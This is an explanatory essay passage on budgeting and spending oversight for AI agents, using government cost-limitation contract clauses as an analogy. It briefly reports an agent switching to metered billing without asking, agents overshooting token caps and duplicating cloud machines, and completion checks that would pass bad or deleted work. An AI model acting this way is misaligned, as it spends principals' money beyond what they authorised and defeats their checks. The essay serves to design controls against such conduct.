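An agent following this model would first give the principal an estimate. Agents forecast their own use poorly, so the agent should base the estimate on earlier runs or a trial run where possible, and explain where the number came from.

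On a job estimated at $200, the 75% mark is $150. The clause counts costs that the contractor expects soon as well as those it has already incurred, so notice is due before spending reaches that mark. If the estimate is E, the agent spends r dollars a minute and it looks h minutes ahead, it should report when it has spent

0.75 × E − r × h

An agent that spends $2 a minute and looks 15 minutes ahead should report at $120. The principal then has 40 minutes to respond before spending reaches $200. If the agent waited until $150, the principal would have 25 minutes.

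Software can apply this rule by keeping a running total, so it works even when the agent is too optimistic. The duty to report a wrong estimate requires judgement, but it can produce a much earlier warning. Suppose the agent has spent $30 of an estimated $200 when it finds that the fault it is fixing occurs in ten places instead of one, and that the job will cost $600. It should report this immediately, while the other $170 is still unspent.

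*Limitation of cost or funds* (2011), a clause that the US Department of Education adds to its contracts, requires a notice to include the original estimate, the costs so far, the expected cost of finishing, the reasons for the increase and the date by which the contractor needs more money to avoid a delay. An agent could fit all of this into a few lines: "I estimated $200 and have spent $120. Finishing will cost about $180 more, because the fault is in three modules instead of one. I will stop at $200, in about 40 minutes, unless you approve more."

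The principal has a duty too. Under FAR's *Limitation of cost or funds*, the government's contracting officer must promptly tell the contractor in writing whether there will be more money. Until the officer raises the estimate, the contractor doesn't have to continue beyond it, and the government doesn't have to pay costs above it. Silence doesn't count as approval, and a change to the work doesn't authorise extra cost unless it comes with a statement raising the estimate. By the same reasoning, an instruction to keep working until a job is finished doesn't raise an agent's spending limit.

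The analogy is weak in one respect. A contractor that works past the estimate has a strong reason to stop and ask, because it risks its own money. An AI agent has no money of its own at risk, since the principal pays either way.

### When to ask

An agent can carry on working after it sends a report. A question that it needs answered before it continues is more disruptive, because the principal has to stop and think about it and the work may have to wait. Asking is worthwhile if

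p × s > c

where p is the chance that the principal would refuse, s is how much the agent still expects to spend, and c is the cost of the interruption.

If an agent has another $40 to spend and there is a 20% chance that the principal would refuse, asking saves $8 on average, which is more than the $5 cost of interrupting. At the same chance of refusal, asking about less than $25 isn't worth the interruption.

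The $8 figure is correct only if the work is worth nothing to a principal who would refuse. If it is worth $10 to them, stopping saves them only $30 and asking saves $6 on average, which is still enough to justify asking.

The agent has to apply the rule to everything it still expects to spend, not just the next step. If each step costs 50 cents, asking about one step saves ten cents on average, which would never justify an interruption. But 80 such steps cost $40. Once the principal has approved the $40, the agent shouldn't ask again until it expects to exceed that amount, because the principal is now unlikely to refuse.

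An agent should always ask before changing how its work is paid for. If a subscription runs out and the agent switches to metered billing, as the Codex session did, it often can't say how much it will spend, because metered billing has no built-in limit. The new charges may also fall outside the limits the principal set. A principal who chose a fixed price has already shown some reluctance to pay by the unit, and so is fairly likely to refuse.

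### Leaving something usable

An agent that stops at its limit should leave work that the principal can use. Eight agents in Sonthalia and colleagues' experiment delivered nothing. They could have avoided this by saving a rough set of answers early and updating it as they found better ones.

Stopping properly also takes money. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software that reserves part of an agent's budget so that the agent can still write a handoff if it hits the limit. On the $200 job, an agent might stop its main work at $190 and spend the last $10 recording what it has finished, what it has ruled out and what remains, and shutting down any machines it has rented.

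An agent also shouldn't be the only judge of whether it has finished. A program that compared the number of answers with the number of items would have caught the run that stopped after 49. Bhardwaj and colleagues require such a check before a step counts as done, and the agent must not be able to alter it. These checks can also be faulty. In their own catalogue of agent tasks, they found 47 that could accept bad work. One faulty type of check would pass even if the agent had deleted the file being checked.

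### Why an outside cap is still necessary

All of this depends on the agent cooperating and judging its situation reasonably well. A spending cap set from outside the agent doesn't depend on either, but it has weaknesses too.

Khan found that an agent can overshoot a cap that checks spending only after each call. In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it. A principal can keep this overshoot small by also limiting the length of each reply.

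Cloud billing data also arrives late, so alerts on new machines are a useful addition to a cap. InfoQ recommends setting up the alerts before the agent receives its access key, and giving each agent its own cloud account so that a ban on large machines doesn't affect anyone else. An early alert would have been especially useful in the DN42 case, where the agent repeatedly applied the same set-up template and duplicated its machines each time.

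A principal can also work out the worst case before the run starts. Suppose a job has four steps and the agent may attempt each one up to three times, for at most 12 attempts. Some systems also let a failure in a later step send the work back to an earlier one, with a fresh set of attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if this can happen up to k times, the worst case is the original total multiplied by k + 1. If it can happen twice, the maximum is 12 × 3 = 36 attempts. At $2 per attempt, the job can cost at most $72.

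That guarantee holds only if the maximum of two applies to the whole job and $2 is a true maximum for one attempt. If each step has its own allowance, two steps can keep sending work back to each other forever. Even when the guarantee holds, the agent can waste a lot of money without reaching the bound, because $72 is nine times what the job costs if every step works the first time.

A bound also has no effect unless the software enforces it. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six cases in their own work where they had declared a bound that nothing enforced. A principal can test whether a bound is enforced by setting a very low limit, giving the agent a task that can't succeed and checking that the run stops.
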